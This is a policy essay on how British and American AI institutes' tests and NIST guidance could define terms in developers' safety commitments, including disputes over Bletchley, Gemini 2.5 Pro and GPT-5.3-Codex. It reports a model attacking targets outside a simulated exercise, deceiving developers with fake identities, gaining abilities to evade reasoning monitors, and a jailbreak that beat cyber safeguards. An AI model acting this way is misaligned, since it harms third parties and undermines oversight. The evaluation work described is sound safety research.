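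On 15 April, within days of the Mythos result, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall and Security Minister Dan Jarvis wrote about it in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They reported that AISI had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They added that AISI assessed frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously.

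AISI's own estimate, made in February before it reported on Mythos Preview, was that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. Rounding 4.7 down to 4 raises the growth over a year from about sixfold to eightfold. The ministers' figure may still have been closer to the truth, because AISI later reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the earlier trends, though it could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

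The estimate also depended on the token budget for each task. AISI had used 2.5 million tokens, and in July it found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million. The letter did not state the budget, so its readers could not have known that the estimated speed of progress depended partly on it.

The letter shows that an AISI finding can reach cabinet ministers and, through them, every large company in the country. But Kendall and Jarvis used it to urge businesses to protect themselves by discussing cyber risk at board level, getting a government-backed security certificate and signing up for official warnings. They asked nothing of Anthropic and did not mention its safety framework. AISI had addressed its own advice to businesses too. The finding spread widely as a fact about the model, but no one could learn from it what a developer's promise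 required.

### A later test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's work on Astra related more directly to a developer's commitments. In August, OpenAI promised to work with government agencies to test the model's capabilities. Its system card of 3 September includes a summary of AISI's findings on how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it.

AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing real was at risk. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered whether the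 setting was simulated, and AISI did not know how much this had affected its behaviour.

AISI counted those 60 runs as misbehaviour because it decided that a model can exceed its authority by doing something nobody has expressly forbidden. This decision interprets the word "unauthorized", which OpenAI uses to describe the risks its safeguards must control. OpenAI seems to agree with the interpretation, since in its own test it planted a tempting target beside the assigned one and expected a good model to leave it alone without being told. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attacked the planted target in 55.4% of the hardest cases, and Astra never did.

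OpenAI and AISI used a similar standard, but their tests gave different impressions of Astra. OpenAI said that Astra was "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, AISI announced that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. Both claims can be true, because a model can improve on most measures and get worse on one. If a developer promised to release only models that stay within their authority, someone would still have to choose the test used to judge them.

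To assess monitoring, AISI measured how long a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out its reasoning, again in human working time. The horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also followed instructions about what its written reasoning should look like in 93% of samples, up from 48%. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but AISI had not tested whether Astra could do so and made no claim about how easy the model was to monitor overall.

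### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI has published much less, although NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026. AISI's list of publications includes two joint pre-release tests from late 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 the two institutes published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at cyber tasks. By November, CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

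Ranking models does little to interpret a threshold. Kimi K3 could trail the best American models and still have every capability that a framework describes as dangerous. Its developer, Moonshot, is not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, so the institutes had no Seoul commitment to apply to the model.

A ranking can help indirectly when a developer has already classified one of the models in it. In another study, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If OpenAI had classified one of those closed models as High, that would suggest an open-weight model that matched it would also be High by OpenAI's standard, though the open-weight model's developer could reply that it had promised something different.

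### The test reports beside the system cards

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra can each be compared with the developer's system card on three points. For the first two points, the Astra comparison relies on OpenAI's summary of AISI's findings.

| Question | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the institute name the developer's threshold? | No | No | 0 of 2 |
| Does it say whether the model crossed the threshold? | No | No | 0 of 2 |
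| Does the developer cite the institute's finding when it decides on the threshold or the release? | No, but it took government tests into account in its overall risk assessment | No, but it published the findings in the card | 0 of 2 |

Two cases are a very small sample. Both come from AISI, and they leave out its test of GPT-5.5 and all of CAISI's work. AISI also had no obvious threshold to name for Mythos Preview, which could explain the answers in that case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) assesses the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy for known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic stated that its decision to withhold the model did not result from the policy.

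Anthropic gave the model to several outside groups, including government organisations, and "incorporated the results of this testing into our overall risk assessment". *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's chapter on cybersecurity, lists findings from "external partners" that closely match AISI's, including that the model was the first to solve a cyber range completely and that it failed on an industrial one. But Anthropic relied on its own testing to explain why it was limiting the release.

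Astra is the better case for judging AISI's influence, because OpenAI had a cyber threshold and had promised government testing. OpenAI based its finding that the model was Critical on benchmarks, its own experts' work and Irregular's tests. AISI's results appear elsewhere in the card, in the discussions of behaviour and monitoring. OpenAI accepted that Astra had become harder to monitor, but said its own alignment tests made it confident enough to release the model.

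Developers are willing to cite outsiders when they decide on a threshold. OpenAI cited Irregular, and Anthropic noted that METR's testing of a later model, Mythos 5, was consistent with its own conclusion about automated research. This may be because these organisations tested something close to what the threshold describes, while AISI was pursuing its own questions.

### Whether a repeated test becomes the definition

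Developers can reasonably object that a test result is not a ruling on compliance. AISI can show that a model finishes a range in three of ten attempts, but whether the developer has kept a promise also depends on the promise's wording, the safeguards and any discretion the text leaves to the developer. AISI has never offered to rule on these questions. In its founding paper, it said it would not declare systems safe, and it wrote about Mythos Preview for network defenders.

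A test can come to define a promise even if no one rules on what the promise means. If every evaluator uses the same range with the same budget, people will start to treat finishing it as what "capable of autonomous attack" means, and a developer that wants to use another meaning will have to explain why. The shared meaning would be a focal point in McAdams's sense.

Something similar has happened inside Anthropic. One of its thresholds covers models that "significantly help" groups with some expertise to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, since they make people more productive in general. It rejected that reading because it did not fit the risk the policy was about. It instead tested whether Mythos Preview could match a top research team, and concluded that it could not. Anthropic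 expected to revise the policy's wording later to match its intentions.

The test's standard mattered more than the ordinary meaning of the commitment's wording. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for new weapons, but said that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Both statements can be true if the threshold requires far greater help, but a reader who had only the phrase "significantly help" would probably have concluded that the model crossed it.

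A test that every new model passes can't rank them, but it can still mark a fixed threshold, just as a driving test can define a competent driver even if most people pass. This matters because tests become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for its High cyber threshold because models had become too good at them, and AISI expects undefended cyber ranges to stop distinguishing the best models. For a test to keep marking a threshold, someone has to declare that passing it means crossing the threshold, and keep it available after researchers have lost interest in it.

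The evidence so far favors the objection. AISI has not tied a result to a developer's threshold in either case, and the test that came to define a promise was Anthropic's own. These cases are too few to show that an institute's test could never define one. The next time AISI tests a model covered by a cyber threshold, it could try to do so with little extra work by quoting the developer's wording beside the result and stating the budget, safeguards and success rate it thinks the wording requires.

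## How written guidance gives meaning to a commitment

In written guidance, an institute can explain what a word like "uplift" should mean before anyone tests a model, and it can address every developer at once. Developers then don't know which interpretation will suit their next model, and none can complain that the institute has singled it out. If AISI instead compared a developer's wording with a test result, it would be interpreting one company's promise after seeing how one model performed. But an institute writing guidance has to cover cases it hasn't seen, and a general explanation of a vague word may be just as vague. The American and British guidance published since 2023 is more helpful on how to measure a danger than on how much danger is too much.

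### What NIST means by uplift

The most detailed document is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, which CAISI wrote under its earlier name. It concerns the risk that people will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Developers may pursue its seven objectives "in a manner they deem appropriate", but NIST suggests that those who choose other practices document why their choices work at least as well as the recommended ones. This resembles persuasive authority, because a developer can depart from the guidance and can use that documentation to explain why.

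AI 800-1 covers only "marginal risk", meaning the additional or novel risk a model introduces. To estimate it, NIST recommends comparing the model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. OpenAI's framework uses the word "counterfactual" for a similar idea, but OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. NIST's guidance therefore narrows what "counterfactual" could mean, but its baseline differs from OpenAI's.

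The two baselines diverge as models improve. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with 2021 tools, and each of three successive models raises the success rate by six percentage points.

| Model | Novices who succeed | Rise over the tools of 2021 | Rise over the best existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second | 22% | 12 points | 6 points |
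| Third | 28% | 18 points | 6 points |

If "meaningful" assistance is a rise of at least 15 points, the third model crosses the threshold on OpenAI's baseline. None of the models crosses it on NIST's baseline, although novices have become almost three times as likely to succeed. NIST's baseline suits a decision about whether one more release would make the world more dangerous. OpenAI's seems better for a promise to add safeguards at a certain level of danger, because a developer cannot avoid the threshold by improving its models in small steps. But every model on the market may eventually cross the threshold on a 2021 baseline, including models that add nothing to what attackers can already do.

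NIST recommends that uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a model, have enough participants to "rule out concerning effect sizes", but it does not specify which sizes are concerning. That choice strongly affects how many participants a study needs. Suppose 18% of novices succeed without the model and the model gives them no help. Evaluators would need about 46 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20-percentage-point rise in the success rate with 95% confidence (one-sided), and about 730 to rule out a five-point rise. A developer that worries only about 20-point rises can therefore follow the same advice with a study one-sixteenth the size.

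In one of its examples, NIST suggests that a developer might judge a model's risk manageable if the model scores well below another that laboratory studies have found to provide "sufficient uplift" for making viruses, but NIST doesn't explain how much uplift is sufficient.

NIST's advice on choosing participants is more useful. It recommends that their expertise match that of the people who might misuse the model, and that evaluators test participants' skills instead of relying on self-reports. Evaluators may also want to look closely at participants who do unusually well, since their results could indicate a serious risk even if the average improvement is modest. For claims about novices, NIST suggests comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. OpenAI's tests for its High biology threshold compare the model with experts, so a reader who followed NIST's suggestion would want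 further evidence.

NIST also advises evaluators to account for a determined attacker when they interpret their tests, if that attacker could spend more effort or money than they did getting results from the model. For token budgets, this advice supports the reading that a model "can" do whatever a well-resourced attacker could get it to do. But it doesn't settle which attacker the developer has in mind.

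AI 800-1 is least helpful on what counts as enough protection. The Seoul commitments don't define "adequately mitigated". NIST advises developers to consider changing or delaying a release if they cannot adequately manage its risks, but adequacy depends partly on whether the risks fall within "the organization's risk tolerances", which leaves the developer to decide what is adequate. NIST also suggests a "margin of safety" to allow for errors in the developer's estimate of the risk, and a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but it doesn't say how large the margin should be. AI 800-1 uses the Seoul commitments only to suggest that developers consider aligning their transparency reports with them.

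NIST returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, when its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a new draft, SP 2400-801, until 22 February 2027. Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?*, an updated NASA web page, explains that "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that federal agencies have begun to use following an executive order of 29 September. NIST has also renamed CAISI as CAISSI. If the final uplift guidance fixed both a baseline and a minimum effect, it would do far more than AI 800-1 to settle the meaning of terms like "meaningful" and "significantly help".

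### Benchmarks and a shared testing platform

Developers also promise "evaluations" in their safety frameworks, and CAISI has begun to explain how to carry out one kind properly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a draft called AI 800-2 on 30 January. The draft covers how to choose and run tests that a computer can administer and score, and how to report the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The draft could help someone judge whether a developer had tested its model competently, but competent testing doesn't determine what score should trigger a safeguard.

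CAISI asked which other terms the field should standardise, so developers and their critics could propose definitions of the words in safety frameworks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents findings on the reliability of AI agents, which could help define what a model "can" do when it succeeds only some of the time.

A shorter NIST publication, AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy" and notes that the two may differ, according to ExecutiveGov. Benchmark accuracy is a model's score on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider range of similar questions. Developers could use this distinction immediately. NIST illustrated its statistical method with results from 22 models on three well-known benchmarks.

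Suppose a developer's threshold is 80% and its model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly. The model's benchmark accuracy of 82% is above the threshold. If the questions are a random sample of the subject, the 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from roughly 74% to 90%, so the model's true ability could be above or below the threshold. A commitment about what a model can do is presumably about its ability rather than its score on those 100 questions, so generalized accuracy is the better reading. But the developer would also have to decide what to do when the interval includes the threshold.

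In July 2026 another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, opened a testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Its overview and road map (NIST, 2026) describes voluntary tests on data that developers cannot see beforehand, so they cannot train a model on the answers. NIST provides common data, metrics and scoring. According to Defense One (2026), the aim is a universal rubric.

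None of the platform's first three tasks measures a capability covered by the developers' main thresholds. NIST announced that all three involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The genomics task comes closest, but skill at reading genomic images is weak evidence that a model could help a novice make a virus. The method would still suit a capability threshold well. NIST plans to add tasks over time, and if it added a hidden test of laboratory troubleshooting with fixed scoring, developers could name that test in their frameworks and agree on a pass mark.

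ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another NIST draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to build their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This makes sense for a hospital and a bank, which need different things from a model, but it would be less helpful for two developers that both promise in their frameworks to safeguard against the same biological weapons.

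### British guidance on thresholds and safeguards

The British government published its main guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), before the first AI safety summit in November 2023. It advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and be prepared to pause if those safeguards were not in place. The document is now mainly of historical interest, but it narrowed the meaning of "threshold" in one way, by excluding any threshold that a company sets only after seeing its test results.

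The Seoul commitments followed the same pattern about seven months later. This appears to be the greatest success of any of the guidance, but the government was at least partly passing on what a developer already did, because Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy before the British document appeared. The government's advice also dealt more with the structure of a safety framework than with the level of danger at which a company should act.

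UK AISI later addressed safeguards in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan. A developer states what its safeguards have to achieve, describes the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all of this is enough. In its announcement, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the institute said it expected clear problem statements and evaluation frameworks to help drive progress.

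OpenAI promises to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk. If it followed these principles, it would have to state its own standard for "sufficiently" before seeing the evidence. An outsider could then check the evidence against that standard and argue separately about whether the standard was strict enough. The principles do not specify how small the remaining risk must be, so the meaning of "sufficiently" would still be in doubt, but it would be much harder for OpenAI to resolve that doubt quietly in its own favour.

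AISI went further in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, an imaginary developer's red team, a group that tries to get round the safeguards, estimates how much effort this takes. The developer uses the estimate to work out how many would-be attackers the safeguards would deter and how much risk would remain. It can compare that remaining risk with a limit, which it could not do with the phrase "sufficiently minimized" alone, but it still has to choose the limit.

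No common standard has emerged from this work. A GovAI report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models or decide how much to strengthen them as models improve. It makes seven recommendations organised around four principles, including comparability across companies.

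### Who uses the guidance

Developers show little sign of taking the definitions in their frameworks from these documents. OpenAI chose its own 2021 baseline, for example, and Anthropic wrote its own definition of doubled progress. A company can take best practice into account, as it should under the Seoul commitments, without citing anything, so a lack of citations doesn't prove that the guidance had no influence. But without a citation, outsiders cannot hold a developer to the institute's definition on the ground that the developer adopted it.

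Other evaluators cite the guidance. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published a best-practice document that refers readers to AI 800-2, then still a draft, and a METR protocol for more on testing AI agents. But the network placed "the interpretation of results" outside the document's scope, so it adopted CAISI's advice on method without addressing what the results mean for a developer's promises.

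Government buyers could provide another route. NIST lists a memorandum of understanding under which CAISI supports the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency, in evaluating AI during procurement. Developers that want federal contracts would have a commercial reason to learn CAISI's methods, but they would have a reason to adopt its reading of their safety commitments only if the GSA made that reading a condition of sale.

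California law may eventually encourage citation too. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Developers have plenty of freedom in how they answer, but they would find it hard to leave out a finished NIST definition of uplift.

### How a voluntary cybersecurity text gained legal weight

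NIST has already written one voluntary text that later had legal consequences. In February 2013 President Obama ordered it to develop, with industry, a framework for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. NIST published the first version of the Cybersecurity Framework a year later. Organisations can use it to decide which systems to protect, how to protect them, and how to detect, respond to and recover from an attack. NIST had no power to make private companies follow it.

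In May 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework for their own systems. Ohio then gave private businesses a reason to use it too. *Section 1354.02* of the Ohio Revised Code (2018), which took effect on 2 November 2018, lets a business seek an affirmative defence against lawsuits claiming that poor security led to a breach of personal data. The business must maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. If it proves that it conformed, it can defeat the claim even though the breach happened.

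Almost four years and nine months passed between the Cybersecurity Framework's publication and the Ohio law. NIST first produced a finished text, then federal agencies had to use it, and then a legislature named it in a statute. Ohio did not require anyone to follow the Framework or give NIST any power to enforce it. The Goering Center's *Ohio’s new data protection act* (2019) lists other ways to qualify, including following more detailed NIST publications and, for businesses that a federal law such as the health privacy act already regulates, complying with that law.

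A state could offer AI developers a similar bargain. If someone injured in an attack that a model made possible sued its developer for careless safeguards, the developer would have a defence if it had measured uplift as NIST recommends and acted on the result. A developer that followed a more lenient reading would lose this defence. The earlier game required developers to lose something in that case, and here NIST would not have to penalise anyone.

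Under the Ohio law, judges have to decide what "reasonably conforms" means instead of defining reasonable security from scratch. ZwillGen, a law firm, warned that businesses might struggle to prove conformity because NIST had no standard certification process. The problem would probably be worse for AI 800-1, since a developer could point to its own risk tolerances as the measure of adequate safeguards. A legislature that wanted to offer a legal defence for following such guidance would have to set a standard for adequate safeguards or ask NIST to set one.

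There is also less reason to expect a similar law for AI to follow quickly. Data breaches are common and affect all kinds of businesses, so Ohio's defence stood to benefit many companies. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and they may see less need for protection against lawsuits over catastrophes that have not happened. However, a legislature can consult a few companies more easily than thousands, and those companies already publish the frameworks that a law would draw on.

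### Whether guidance is too slow

Critics can fairly object that AI will have changed by the time an institute finishes its guidance. CAISI released the first draft of AI 800-1 in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, by NIST's count. The comment period for the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). In early December 2026, nearly two years after the second draft, NIST's list of CAISI news showed no final version. AI 800-2 also appears unfinished, eight months after its comment period closed. Meanwhile, Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly.

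Drafting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the delay to AI 800-1, since CAISI needed only about six months to revise and expand the first draft. The text was based partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the administration gave CAISI a new name and role that June. NIST took three other AI publications from draft to final version between 29 April and late July 2024. A NIST official, Pillitteri, told reporters in May 2026 that the administration's priority was speed and that "everything does have to move faster", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

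Guidance that names a particular test or score could be obsolete by the day NIST publishes it. The comment period for the new uplift draft lasts 90 days, and at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete will grow by more than half in that time.

Definitions stay useful for longer than tests. A comparison between novices who use a model and novices who don't will make sense however capable the model becomes, and the choice between a 2021 baseline and a current one will matter more as models improve. NIST could define the baseline, the type of participant and the size of a concerning effect in guidance that it seldom updates, and put the tasks, token budgets and pass marks in an annex that it updates several times a year. The guidance would still need to be specific, because defining "meaningful" with a word as vague as "sufficient" would not clarify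 it.

Developers also don't have to wait for a final version. OpenAI or Anthropic could copy a definition from a draft into its own framework the day after the draft came out, note the draft's date, and replace the definition if NIST revised it. Legislatures, courts and insurers have more reason to wait because they need a text that NIST is unlikely to rewrite or abandon. The delay to AI 800-1 has therefore mainly held up the kind of recognition that Ohio gave the Cybersecurity Framework.

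## Disputes over what a commitment meant, and what the institutes said

Since 2023, critics have several times accused developers of breaking their commitments, usually before anyone had defined the words in dispute. The developers mostly replied that they had not promised what the critics thought. Three of these disputes were largely about wording. They concerned access to models after the Bletchley summit, Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex. In each case, AISI or CAISI knew some of the relevant facts.

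### Access to models after Bletchley

On 2 November 2023, as the first international AI safety summit ended at Bletchley Park, the UK Government (2023) announced that countries and companies had "agreed a ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing". Shortly before the general election of July 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, contrary to the Bletchley agreement, and to report the developer's justification. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, described the agreement as one under which developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute".

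In the summit's own text, no company promised to give AISI a model to evaluate. That text, the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is a chair's statement in which Britain summarised a session between companies, ten countries and the European Union. The companies "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. The governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries", working with other governments as appropriate. Most of the companies present developed their models in the United States. Britain also announced that AISI would build an evaluation process in time for the next models.

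Six days later Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, gave MPs a stronger account, recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He said nine leading developers had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models for the most extreme risks before release. He also described agreement on a broad principle that governments should get a model in the same form as the public. Officials could test a chatbot if that was what a company planned to offer, but they needed the whole model if the company planned to publish it. Clifford also mentioned separate access agreements between the companies and the new institute, but said he could not go into great detail.

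The promise has three versions: the published statement's, Clifford's and Greg Clark's, in order of increasing strictness. A developer that gave its model only to the US institute would have kept the promise as Clifford described it but broken it as Clark described it. The difference mattered for Meta, whose president of global affairs at the time, Nick Clegg, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute.

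Clifford's version seems the most defensible. The statement's wording is weaker, but under Paley's test the other side's understanding matters, and the companies almost certainly knew what the British government thought it had obtained. Outsiders understood it the same way. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, a law firm's account of the summit, reported that government officials would examine the companies' models. A company that thought this overstated its promise had good reason to say so at the time. Greg Clark's version goes too far, unless the separate access agreements said more than Clifford revealed, because neither Clifford's version nor the statement required the companies to use AISI as the tester.

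Even Clifford's version covered only the "next generation" of models. He expected the models of 2024 to cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost OpenAI about $60 million. By that measure, a next-generation model would cost at least $600 million, so a developer could have argued that the promise didn't cover a cheaper model released in early 2024.

Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had not yet given AISI the access they had agreed to. Computer Weekly raised this with the responsible department, which replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). In May 2024, AISI referred to "the testing agreement at Bletchley", reported "real engagement" from the leading companies, and said it had tested one frontier model before its release. It evidently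 thought the companies had agreed to something, but it did not explain what, or whether any of them had failed to do it.

Nobody settled the question in public, but it became less pressing for Anthropic and OpenAI after they let the British and American institutes test models before release later that year. The committee had asked for names, but the government's policy was not to comment. In January 2026 an MP or peer asked which developers had given AISI their latest models before release, and the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the subject (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*).

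### When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. Google called the release "experimental", but TIME reported that within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April the head of product for Gemini said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, its usual summary of such tests, at the production launch. Google published the card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety, and added a 17-page document on specific evaluations on 28 April.

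In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK, the campaign group behind the letter, now lists 63 signatories. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". The signatories asked the company to adopt that definition of deployment, set a timetable for future safety reports, and name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul.

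The parliamentarians are surely right that Google deployed the model on 25 March. "Experimental" describes what Google planned to do with the model, and hundreds of millions of people could already use it. But the letter overstates what follows from this, because the Seoul text did not clearly require a report that day. In that text, "before deploying" concerns when a company must assess a model's risks, and Google said it had done that. The promises to be publicly transparent and to explain outsiders' involvement come in later paragraphs, which set no date.

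The campaigners' own background document, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, is more careful. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of the paragraph on assessing risks, but alleges an explicit violation of the last paragraph, on explaining outsiders' involvement. Google had not answered when Fortune (2025) asked in April whether either institute had evaluated Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the document of 28 April referred only to unnamed "third-party external testers".

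This is the stronger charge, because even that weak promise requires some explanation. Google could reply that the paragraph covers how it involves outsiders in general and does not require it to list each model's testers. AGORA's text of the commitments refers to "the process of assessing the risks of their AI models and systems", which fits either reading. But even as a general account, the reference to unnamed testers was thin, because it left unclear whether any government was involved.

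An interpreter would also have had to decide how late a report can be when the promise has no deadline. Google's delay looks ordinary compared with other developers' practice. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool in 2025, and at the end of August xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, released in July. But public reporting is presumably meant to let people judge a model's risks while the information can still affect how they use it, and by that standard three weeks is a long time for a model with so many users. AISI could have recommended that companies publish on the day of release or explain any delay.

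AISI's role in the dispute became public in August, when a Google spokesperson told TIME that the company had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. AISI must have known when it received the model, and it could have disclosed the date without interpreting Google's commitment. Its silence left the parliamentarians and journalists arguing about what Google had to reveal while AISI held part of the information.

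Google never conceded the point, although its behaviour may have changed. The parliamentary question of January 2026 was based on the premise that Google DeepMind had given AISI its next major model, Gemini 3, before release. It is unclear whether the letter contributed to this.

A similar argument began the following month. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for an updated "Deep Think" mode. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account of several such cases, Google replied that the older model's evaluations applied. Google later added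 that it had run further tests and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing condition

That February, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards listed in one row of a table in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released the coding model, which was the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework's safeguards for that level include some "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". They are meant to stop a model that works against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do, while staff use it inside the company.

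OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledged that the company was monitoring internal use of the model asynchronously, so the monitoring could not block a harmful action as it happened, and that this would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. But OpenAI added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

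OpenAI told Nolan that the Midas Project had misinterpreted its framework (*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". thezvi agreed with Calvin and thought that OpenAI had violated its framework (*ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*).

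OpenAI's condition appears in the column of the cybersecurity row that describes the risks. OpenAI warns there that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to get past the company's controls could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. The column that lists the safeguards omits this condition but includes others. Safeguards against misuse apply to external deployment, and those against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have written the autonomy condition into that column too.

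The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", supports OpenAI's reading, because the only risk in the row that misalignment safeguards would obviously address is the one that involves autonomy. If a model lacked that ability, the safeguards might have little to guard against. But the framework deals with long-range autonomy elsewhere, and there it suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would largely repeat that suggestion. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI calls the report requirement a "potential response", so the cybersecurity row could be a firmer version of it. On balance, the critics' reading fits the words better, though "ambiguous" is not an absurd description of a row whose columns support different readings.

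The timing counts against OpenAI because it announced what it had meant in the document that accompanied the model's release, when the stricter reading would have required more safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before the release.

Both institutes had tested the model before its release, and OpenAI summarised their results in the system card. AISI spent about ten hours looking for a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid. It found a single message that succeeded on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests, with up to 200 tries at each. CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens.

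CAISI's finding bears directly on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but does not prove that it did, because the summary does not explain how much CAISI's experts guided the model. Irregular's results in the same card point the other way, since the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. CAISI does not appear to have joined the public argument about this ability, although it had watched the model work for longer than most outsiders could.

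California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the meaning of one row might also decide whether OpenAI owed a penalty. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a company releases its model.

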